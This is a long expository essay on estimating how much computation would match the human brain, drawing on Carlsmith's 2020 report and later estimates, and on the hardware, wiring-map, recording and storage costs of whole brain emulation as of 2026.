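An argument that rules out something existing machines do is refuted as decisively as one that rules out something brains do. Some critics have compared language models to n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. Guerzhoy points out that an n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. Anyone who concludes from this comparison that language models cannot reason has to explain the systems that Genewein and colleagues describe. One produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Another found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. These achievements do not make the systems generally intelligent,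 so they do not refute arguments that concern only abilities the systems still lack.

An argument that fails the test gives no reason to reject a route, but its failure is not evidence that the route works. The objections most likely to pass concern a specific method and a specific resource, such as the claim that a certain design would need more training text than people have ever written. Brains do not learn the way such a design does, so their existence does not refute the claim. Whether it is correct depends on how much text exists and how much the design needs.

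## Estimating how much computation would match a human brain

Every route to general AI needs a computer that can run the finished system. The human brain is the only known system that does everything general AI would have to do, so researchers have tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would match it. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares four ways of making this estimate. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for the report.

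Carlsmith tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform, including learning new ones. The estimate does not establish the minimum, because a more efficient design than the brain's might need less computation. It also assumes that the right software already exists, and that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

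### Counting the signals between neurons

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons. When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to other neurons. There the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The mechanistic method, to which Carlsmith gives the most weight, estimates how much computation it would take to model these processes in just enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. It assumes that events inside a cell affect behaviour only if they change the signals it sends to other cells. A model that reproduces these signals can then leave out most of the cell's chemistry.

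The central calculation has three factors:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Many earlier estimates used firing rates of 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a lower rate mainly because spikes take a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may show higher rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

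The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike comes from treating a synapse as a single number, its strength. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by that amount, which a computer can reproduce with one addition. The addition does not need to be precise, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits (binary digits) or fewer. The high figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the way a spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to track this.

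The model must also compute when each neuron fires. This may add significantly to the total even though there are at least a thousand synapses per neuron, because a simulated neuron typically needs updating about every millisecond, whereas the calculation above counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. The amount of computation depends heavily on how the neuron is modeled.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
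|---|---|---|---|
| The simple unit in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 | 1 millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows electrical currents through the cell's membrane | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron | about 10⁷ | 1 millisecond | 10²¹ |

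Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than necessary, so he also estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing. The agreement between the two ranges is weaker support than it looks, because he did not choose the low and high values independently. He started with 1 FLOP per spike and checked what up to 100 FLOPs per spike would cover.

### What dendrites, learning and glia would add

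Neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, which are branching extensions of the cell. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways and produce spikes of their own, but simple models treat them as wires that carry signals to the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, the dendrites had five to ten times as many spikes as the cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested why modeling dendrites might still take little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP and computing a response takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and computes its own response before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendritic tree cannot have more such branches than inputs, the total can grow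 by a factor of 11 at most.

This argument compares the branching neuron with a simple one that adds up all its inputs at every step. The central calculation assumes less computation, because it counts only the spikes that arrive. A neuron whose 1,000 inputs each carry one spike per second receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes about 1 FLOP to process. If the model also has to update 100 branches every millisecond, even at 1 FLOP each, the computation rises about a hundredfold. So the tree argument does not justify keeping the headline range unless a model can skip most of those updates. Carlsmith acknowledges the problem and thinks dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in how much computation it takes to model firing.

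The strongest evidence in Carlsmith's report for a much higher figure comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues. In 2020, they trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. Running one for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed the effects of one type of receptor from the detailed model, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

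Beniaguev and colleagues expected that smaller networks might do the same job, and their target was a computer model whose accuracy nobody had fully established. A system can also be hard to predict without being able to do equally difficult work. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't run a supercomputer's programs. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed the more direct test of teaching one living neuron a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that the simple models leave out a great deal.

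Learning requires extra computation because the model must change with experience. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes about twice as much computation as running a network without learning. Simpler "Hebbian" rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it joins, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. One model with a more elaborate synapse multiplies the computation by 2 to 30. All of these fit within 100 FLOP per spike if the rest of the model is simple. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording objected that the brain may also learn by adjusting its ion channels, the gates that let charged particles through a cell's membrane. If so, an estimate based on the number of synapses would start from too small a number, because ion channels are far more numerous.

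Glia are about as numerous as neurons. If modelling each one took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including them would roughly double the total, a small change in a range that spans a factor of 10,000. They also use far less energy than neurons and mostly signal more slowly. They can still affect behaviour. In zebrafish, for example, glial cells called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions are failing and then trigger a change in behaviour. Carlsmith similarly thinks that the chemicals that adjust whole groups of neurons are important to what the brain does, but probably take little computation to include because they act slowly and over wide areas.

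### Where neuroscientists disagree with the count

Some of the neuroscientists and modellers Carlsmith interviewed were sceptical of low estimates. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, preferred to plan for the most demanding case until someone shows which details a model can leave out. He also warned that simple models may have succeeded because the circuits happened to be easy. Eric Jonas thought dendrites could conceivably require ten to 100,000 times as much computation as the simplest model of a neuron. Erik De Schutter pointed out that nobody can reliably measure how a neuron's output depends on the pattern of signals across its synapses. Without that measurement, researchers cannot test whether a simple model is good enough.

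Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. Some experts start with a simple model and want evidence that it fails, while others start with the full biology and want evidence that they can safely simplify it. Current experiments seldom settle the matter because nobody knows what task most neural circuits perform. Carlsmith did not interview a representative sample of experts, and he suspects that the way they were selected favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates.

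The estimate also depends on how operations are counted. A model that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, performs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. Even at 1 FLOP per update, the low end of that range, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, equals the high end of the mechanistic range.

Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. Carlsmith applies the method to the V100, a graphics chip that Nvidia sold for AI work. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Somebody who did not understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and get 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high because a single FLOP uses many transistors. Groups of neurons may similarly work together to represent one quantity. Researchers have found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in local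 networks of thousands of neurons.

For these reasons and others, Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is more likely to be below the range than above it. The chip example seems better at showing that the method is unreliable in general. The method overestimates when the parts are simpler than the useful operations, as transistors are. But it would underestimate if each neuron were more like a chip than a transistor, and Beniaguev and colleagues' result suggests this may be the case.

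### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, at least roughly, and multiplies the computation the computer uses by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. This avoids the question of which details of the brain matter.

The retina is a popular choice, because neuroscientists can control the light that enters it and record the signals that leave along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec assumed that its job is to detect edges and motion. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, each detection took about 100 calculations, so ten detections per second for each fibre would take

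10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second.

The brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, mass, energy use or synapses. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the whole brain.

The retina also does things that Moravec left out, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to different levels of light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict its output spikes. Carlsmith uses two of these networks to estimate 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for a brain. His retina estimate is at least 10,000 times Moravec's, even though the retina is one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system. Some of the gap probably arises because reproducing exact spikes is harder than doing the retina's job, and some because the networks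 may have been larger than necessary.

Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex, the region of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, a pace at which the program would need 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The middle estimate assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s. It also assumes that this kind of recognition occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, which itself holds 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons. The task would then use between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the brain, so the whole would need

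10¹² × (10³ to 10⁴) = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

Other assumptions give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

Carlsmith gives these figures less weight than the mechanistic ones and calls some of the inputs "very made-up". The visual cortex does more than classify images. In mice, for example, the animal's own movements predict some of the activity there, so it may not make sense to ask what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces. The retina has a clearer function, but it probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer feedback connections. Still, the results for the visual cortex are some evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would require assuming that the image classifier does only about a thousandth of what 1 percent of the primary visual cortex does.

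### The limit set by energy

The limit method starts with the energy that the brain consumes. According to Landauer's principle, a result in physics, erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat. Erasure turns two possible states of a memory into one, and the lost disorder has to reappear in the surroundings. The minimum is

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

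20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

The next step is to convert bits into FLOP. An ordinary FLOP takes two numbers and outputs one of the same length. Unless the computer keeps one of the inputs, an 8-bit operation erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do about 10²¹ such operations per second. Current designs for digital multiplication erase about 500 bits for each 8-bit result, which would reduce the maximum to about 10¹⁹ per second.

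These limits apply to a computer that runs on as much power as the brain, and need not apply to the brain itself. In theory, a machine can carry out any computation while erasing very little, by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. If the brain did this, matching it might take many FLOP for every bit it erased. To get an upper limit, Carlsmith therefore also has to assume that the brain's smallest useful operation erases at least one bit, or releases as much heat as if it had, and that a single FLOP can reproduce such an operation.

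The evidence for the premise about heat is good. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than 10¹⁰ times Landauer's minimum. Even one molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells use, releases more than 30 times the minimum, and the brain's 20 watts can supply only about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules per second. Brains are also warm and noisy, with large components, whereas nearly reversible computers would require extraordinarily precise engineering. However, Michael Frank, a specialist in such computers, thought some brain processes might be nearly reversible. Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but does not regard this as a strict physical limit. The best evidence for this bound is how much energy brain cells use, and it hardly depends on Landauer's principle.

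The communication method compares how quickly brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the V100 chip moves data at least as fast as the brain, which might suggest that the brain's computation is no greater than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike at a synapse as one step through a network. In a standard test, supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and the same ratio would give the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both calculations assume that evolution balanced communication and computation much as human engineers do, and Carlsmith puts little weight on them.

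### The overall estimate and later ones

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹. These probabilities are one person's judgement after weighing methods whose estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. They also allow for software that works quite differently from the brain and may need less computation. Arithmetic is an extreme example, since a computer can almost instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers, which takes a person an enormous number of neural spikes.

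Estimates published since then have not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes its figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s from Carlsmith. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, from a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, as a convenient unit and does not claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. It also says that including dendrites, glia and slow chemical signals raises the estimate by orders of magnitude, a less optimistic view than Carlsmith's.

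*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives higher figures, from 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by one calculation and 6.24 × 10¹⁸ by another. The first range matches 86 billion neurons multiplied by 1,000 to 10,000 operations, repeated 1,000 to 2,000 times per second. That rate is based on the shortest possible gap between two spikes, so it is the fastest a neuron could fire. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same multiplication gives roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from using maximum instead of average firing rates, and the higher figures are not evidence that neurons are more complicated than Carlsmith supposed.

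### Comparing the estimates with computers in 2026

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed about 4 × 10¹⁷. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the peak speed of such hardware has roughly tripled every two years. At that rate, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would grow to about 3 × 10¹⁵ in six years. Nvidia's B200, which AI data centres use in 2026, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, close to this trend. The table shows how many B200s each estimate would require at full speed.

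| Estimate for the human brain | FLOP/s | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| More likely than not enough, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Top of the mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 50 |
| Highest figure in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 3,000 |
| Less than a 10 percent chance of needing more, according to Carlsmith | 10²¹ | 500,000 |
| One of Beniaguev and colleagues' networks for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 1,000,000 |

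A cluster of 100,000 B200s, within the range that developers already use for training, has a peak of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. That exceeds most of the estimates but not the two highest.

Memory makes the comparison less favourable. Storing one byte for each synapse takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes. A B200 holds about 2 × 10¹¹ bytes in its fast memory, so the system would need 500 to 5,000 chips even if a single chip could do the arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the speed at which chips can read their memory has grown only about 1.6-fold every two years, so processors increasingly wait for data. The memory needs of emulations depend on how much biological detail they include.

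The comparison weakens the objection that no affordable computer could run general AI. That objection now holds only if the brain's computation is near the top of the estimates or the proposed route is far less efficient than the brain. The comparison is little help in estimating how much computation it would take to create the system. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computation to predict when developers could afford to train general AI, but they had to add assumptions about training that are not in Carlsmith's report.

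Having enough hardware also does not mean that anyone knows what to run on it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. A Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would take about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s in total, which an ordinary laptop can easily provide. Yet according to Carlsmith, as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. The modellers had ample computing power but did not know enough about how the worm's neurons behave. A faster computer would help brain-inspired AI only by letting researchers test more candidate principles.

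## Whole brain emulation: pricing what it requires

Emulating a brain requires a fast computer, a map of the brain's wiring, recordings of living neurons to set up and check the model, and rules that describe how each part behaves. Published figures let us roughly price most of these, but nobody can yet price the rules.

### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap relies on the hypothesis that builders can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, which makes the task much easier. They need a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. They could have both without knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is.

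The computing power required depends on how small the simulated parts are. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates differ widely across levels 4 to 6, which most specialists at their workshop expected to be sufficient. The last column converts each estimate into a number of B200 chips running at full speed.

| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain | B200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Spikes passing between whole neurons | 10¹⁸ | 500 |
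| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in many compartments of each neuron | 10²² | 5 million |
| 6 | The same, plus chemical concentrations in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 5 billion |

A large company could afford level 4 today. Level 5 would take 50 clusters of 100,000 chips, and level 6 is out of reach. The experts' preferred range, levels 4 to 6, spans a factor of ten million in computing power, so the budget depends on which level emulation requires.

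### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a mathematical version of the difference between simulation and emulation. Suppose that a brain is in state x at time t and receives input I. Its next state and its output O are

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model with its own internal rule F simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. If the brain is chaotic, no model could strictly pass even the first test for long, because tiny initial differences would grow until the model and the brain diverged. But brains work despite considerable internal noise, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than that noise.

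Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction in their 2025 report and add a "minimal brain emulation", the least that a model must include to be a candidate. The report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five conditions:

- The model covers nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate map of the synapses determines its wiring.
- It distinguishes diverse types of cell.
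- Each neuron is at least a point neuron, a unit with no spatial structure that adds up its inputs and fires.
- It runs at the timescale of individual spikes.

The original report defines "nearly all" as 90 percent of neurons, and the web edition defines it as 95 percent of both neurons and brain volume. A model that meets every condition may still get the animal's behavior wrong, so Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as a separate measurement.

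These five conditions do not include learning. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the project's leader, Schons (2026), also requires activity-driven changes in wiring, some non-neuronal cells, and modulatory systems such as hormones. Anyone assessing emulation as a route to general AI should use this longer list, because a system that cannot learn new tasks lacks the range of abilities that defines general AI.

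### Recording living neurons

Modellers use recordings to set quantities that a wiring map does not reveal, such as how readily a cell fires, and later to check the finished model's predictions. No recording yet captures every spike in a whole brain, even in a small animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues use 200 samples per second from each neuron as a benchmark. That is 14 billion samples per second for a mouse, which has 70 million neurons, and about 17 trillion for a human. The largest recording of a mouse brain covers a million neurons, each sampled twice a second, so it falls short of the mouse benchmark by a factor of 7,000 and of the human one by a factor of nearly nine million. According to the project's three-page overview, also titled *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), the capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, closing the mouse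 gap would take about 55 years, if physical limits allowed it.

Microscopes may not be able to record activity throughout a human brain. They can watch many neurons at once if the cells carry a protein that glows when they are active, but brain tissue scatters light. Ordinary fluorescence microscopy reaches only 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres into the tissue. Two-photon microscopy reaches 0.6 to 0.8 millimetres, because it uses infrared light, which scatters less, and because the protein glows only where two photons arrive almost simultaneously, which happens only at the laser's focus. Three-photon microscopy reaches about 1.3 millimetres, but it is slower and heats the tissue more. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high.

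Recording faster or from more neurons also makes the signal noisier, because the laser in these microscopes scans from point to point and has less time for each neuron. A stronger laser would compensate, but only up to the point where it damages the tissue. The most common glowing proteins respond to calcium, which enters a neuron when it fires, and many of them fade too slowly to separate one spike from the next. Proteins that respond directly to voltage are fast enough, but they sit only in the cell's thin membrane and change brightness by 2 to 50 percent, whereas calcium sensors can change by more than 1,000 percent. The best voltage recording in a mouse follows about 300 neurons at 400 samples per second.

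Electrodes record every spike, but only from nearby cells. During human brain surgery, a single modern probe has recorded about 100 neurons at once, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Covering a whole brain would take so many probes that they would destroy the tissue being measured. Another proposal is to scatter sensors less than a tenth of a millimetre wide through the brain and use ultrasound to power and read them. Researchers have tried this in the nerves and muscles of rodents, but nobody has shown how to deliver such sensors throughout a brain.

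Small animals pose different problems. Air-filled tubes in a fruit fly's brain scatter light, and a crawling worm's head swings too quickly for current algorithms to follow. These look like problems that better engineering could solve. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that recording every neuron individually in a human brain will never be possible.

Even a complete recording of a brain's activity would not settle how its neurons work, because many different settings of a model can reproduce the same activity. Researchers learn more by switching a neuron on or off with light and measuring how the others respond. A fly's 140,000 neurons form about 20 billion ordered pairs, far too many to test. Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the wiring map to pick out the pairs that share a synapse, which are about 0.01 percent of the total, or about two million. This shortcut works less well the more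 neurons influence each other without a synapse, for instance through chemicals that diffuse.

Whole brain emulation is not viable if it requires recording activity across the whole human brain. The fallback is to learn in small animals how brain structure determines activity, then rely mostly on a map of the human brain's structure.

### What a wiring map costs

Mapping starts after death, when technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, but it splits some neurons into pieces and merges others together. People have to find and correct these errors, and this proofreading is the most expensive part of mapping.

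Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons in a larger brain gives a first estimate of the cost of mapping it.

| Cost per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
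|---|---|---|
| $16,500, the first worm | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $100, larval zebrafish | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $14.30 | $1 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $1.16 | $81 million | $100 billion |

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* treats $1 billion as a plausible budget for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. To meet those budgets, the cost per neuron would have to fall from the zebrafish level by a factor of 7 for the mouse and 86 for the human. The cost per neuron has fallen 165-fold since 1986, so neither reduction seems absurd.

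But the $100 figure comes from an animal with small neurons, and mammalian neurons are much larger and more branched. A zebrafish larva has about 100,000 neurons in 0.08 cubic millimetres, so at $100 each the map costs about $125 million per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a mouse brain of 440 cubic millimetres would cost $55 billion, or nearly $800 per neuron, and a human brain would cost about $150 trillion. This correction is crude, but it roughly agrees with Schons's estimate of about $1,000 per neuron for proofreading alone in rodents. Checking one mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. The costs in the table are therefore too low by about a factor of ten for any method that still relies on people to correct the tracing.

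In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, produced a more detailed estimate for the mouse. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project might take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that a human brain would require 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel for a decade.

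Researchers have imaged only small pieces of either brain finely enough to see synapses. The largest published piece of mouse brain in the 2025 report is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had cleaned just over 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million programme whose projects include imaging 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of the mouse brain. Schons reports target dates of 2028 for a sample of about that size and 2033 for the infrastructure to map a whole mouse brain. Changes in the agency's priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected one of the main projects, though its technical work has apparently continued.

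The human sample also measures about one cubic millimetre. A whole brain is about 1.2 to 1.4 million times larger, so the sample is roughly 0.00007 percent of it. The main text of Zanichelli and colleagues gives this figure, but one of their tables gives 0.000001 percent, which is too small by a factor of about 70.

Storage is easier to calculate. To follow the thinnest fibres, each voxel (the three-dimensional version of a pixel) should be about 10 nanometres on a side, so a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. At 2 bytes each, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres takes

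500 × 10¹⁵ × 2 = 10¹⁸ bytes,

or one exabyte, and a human brain takes 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, two to three thousand times as much. The web edition gives half these amounts, which is what 1 byte per voxel would produce. The human sample offers a check. It generated 1.4 petabytes, and dividing by its share of the brain gives 2 zettabytes.

At an illustrative price of $15 per terabyte, storing the mouse data would cost $15 million and storing the human data would cost $30 billion to $42 billion, a large part of a $100 billion budget. However, one compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without harming the tracing, which could reduce the cost for the human data to about $300 million.

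### What expansion microscopy and barcodes might change

Light microscopes are cheaper and faster than electron microscopes, but they cannot separate objects closer than about 200 nanometres, and many parts of a neuron are 10 to 20 times smaller than that. Expansion microscopy overcomes this limit by infusing the tissue with a polymer that swells and pulls everything apart evenly. After a 16-fold expansion, one team achieved an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres across the image and 50 in depth, enough to trace all the neurons in a sample of mouse cortex.

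That team imaged a million cubic micrometres in 6.5 hours. A mouse brain is 440,000 times larger, so imaging one at the same speed would take about 330 microscope-years, or 65 microscopes running for five years. A human brain would take nearly 900,000 microscope-years. Imaging a mouse brain this way looks manageable, but the method would have to become far faster for a human brain.

Expanded tissue can also carry coloured labels for particular proteins, which electron microscopes cannot show. The non-profit E11 Bio uses such labels to try to reduce the cost of proofreading. It uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron makes its own combination, which serves as a barcode. If each protein were either present or absent, there would be 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. When the tracing software loses track of a fibre, it can look for the same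 barcode further on, even across gaps of hundreds of micrometres. In a test on about 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with barcodes as with a single colour. Because living cells have to make the barcodes, the method does not transfer easily to a brain donated after death.

Google's PATHFINDER deals with the same problem in software. Trained on thousands of checked reconstructions to recognize the shapes of real neurons, it rejects implausible joins between fragments. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would lower the Wellcome estimate for proofreading a mouse brain from $7–21 billion to $90–260 million, about as much as the imaging costs.

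Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, though the essay's introduction gives $100 million. Multiplying the $100 million by 1,000, roughly the ratio of human to mouse neurons, gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome. But imaging and storage grow with volume, and the human brain has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's, so $300 billion seems as defensible. Both figures assume almost completely automated proofreading in mammals, which is still an extrapolation, although the evidence for it has improved quickly.

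### Running the model

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating each neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, for neuron models ranging from a single point to five compartments. The table lists the resulting totals beside those from the web edition.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 1 to 2 terabytes | 1 to 3 petabytes |
| Speed, from the figures per neuron | 0.02 to 0.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.03 to 0.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
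| Speed, according to the web edition | 5 to 10 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The two versions' memory estimates agree, but their speed estimates differ greatly. This difference matters less than its size suggests, because a model would fill a chip's memory before it used up the chip's processing capacity, or at about the same time. One of Nvidia's largest current chips holds 288 gigabytes, so a mouse model would fill the memory of four to seven of them. By the lower speed estimate, its arithmetic would use only a fraction of one chip's processing capacity.

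Processors also have to wait for data. When a model neuron fires, the computer must look up the thousands of neurons that neuron connects to and make a small change to each. Their records are scattered across memory, so fetching them takes longer than the calculation. In a large model, many of these records are on other machines, so the signal has to travel over a network. This is why Schons allows 20 chips for a mouse model and 20,000 for a human one, and still expects the human model to spend most of its time moving data.

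A supercomputer in Shenzhen has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and ran on 18,432 of the machine's nodes. The run sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 percent of those nodes' combined peak. Holding the model in memory took at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2.7 petabytes.

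The network was as hard to use efficiently as the memory. Each process sent spikes to an average of about 19,000 others, in messages of about 357 bytes. The links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would have used about 4 percent of their capacity. Feng and colleagues bundled messages going in the same direction. They also used the time real spikes take to travel along nerve fibres, since the computer can deliver messages during that delay without falling behind. With these changes, the whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard methods.

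One of CerebroSim's memory-saving techniques would not work for an emulation. The program draws its model's connections at random from statistical distributions, so it can discard a synapse after using it and regenerate the same one later from the same random seed. An emulation's wiring comes from a particular brain and can't be regenerated this way, so it would have to be stored. Even at 10 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses would take a petabyte. An emulation's synapses would also have to change as it learned. CerebroSim's are fixed, because its builders judged the biological evidence too thin to set rules for learning across a whole brain.

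Speed could matter more for general AI than for neuroscience. An earlier model with 86 billion neurons, built at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain on 14,012 graphics chips. A copy of an educated adult might be useful at that speed, but a generic brain that had to learn from 20 years of experience would need at least 1,300 years to do so.

Even so, hardware looks like the most nearly solved of the three requirements if simple neuron models are enough. AI developers already use clusters several times larger than the 20,000 chips that Schons allows. This conclusion would no longer hold if emulation needed the detail of level 5 in the 2008 roadmap.

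### Counting measurements instead of neurons

Feng and colleagues simulated 86 billion neurons, but that number is a poor measure of how close anyone is to emulation. They built their model from brain scans that divide the cortex into 18,432 blocks and the rest of the brain into 1,536. On average, a block of cortex stands for nearly 900,000 neurons and a block elsewhere for more than 45 million. The scans constrain how strongly blocks connect, but the model connects individual neurons at random. By the 2025 report's definition, the model is a simulation rather than an emulation because it lacks an accurate map of the synapses.

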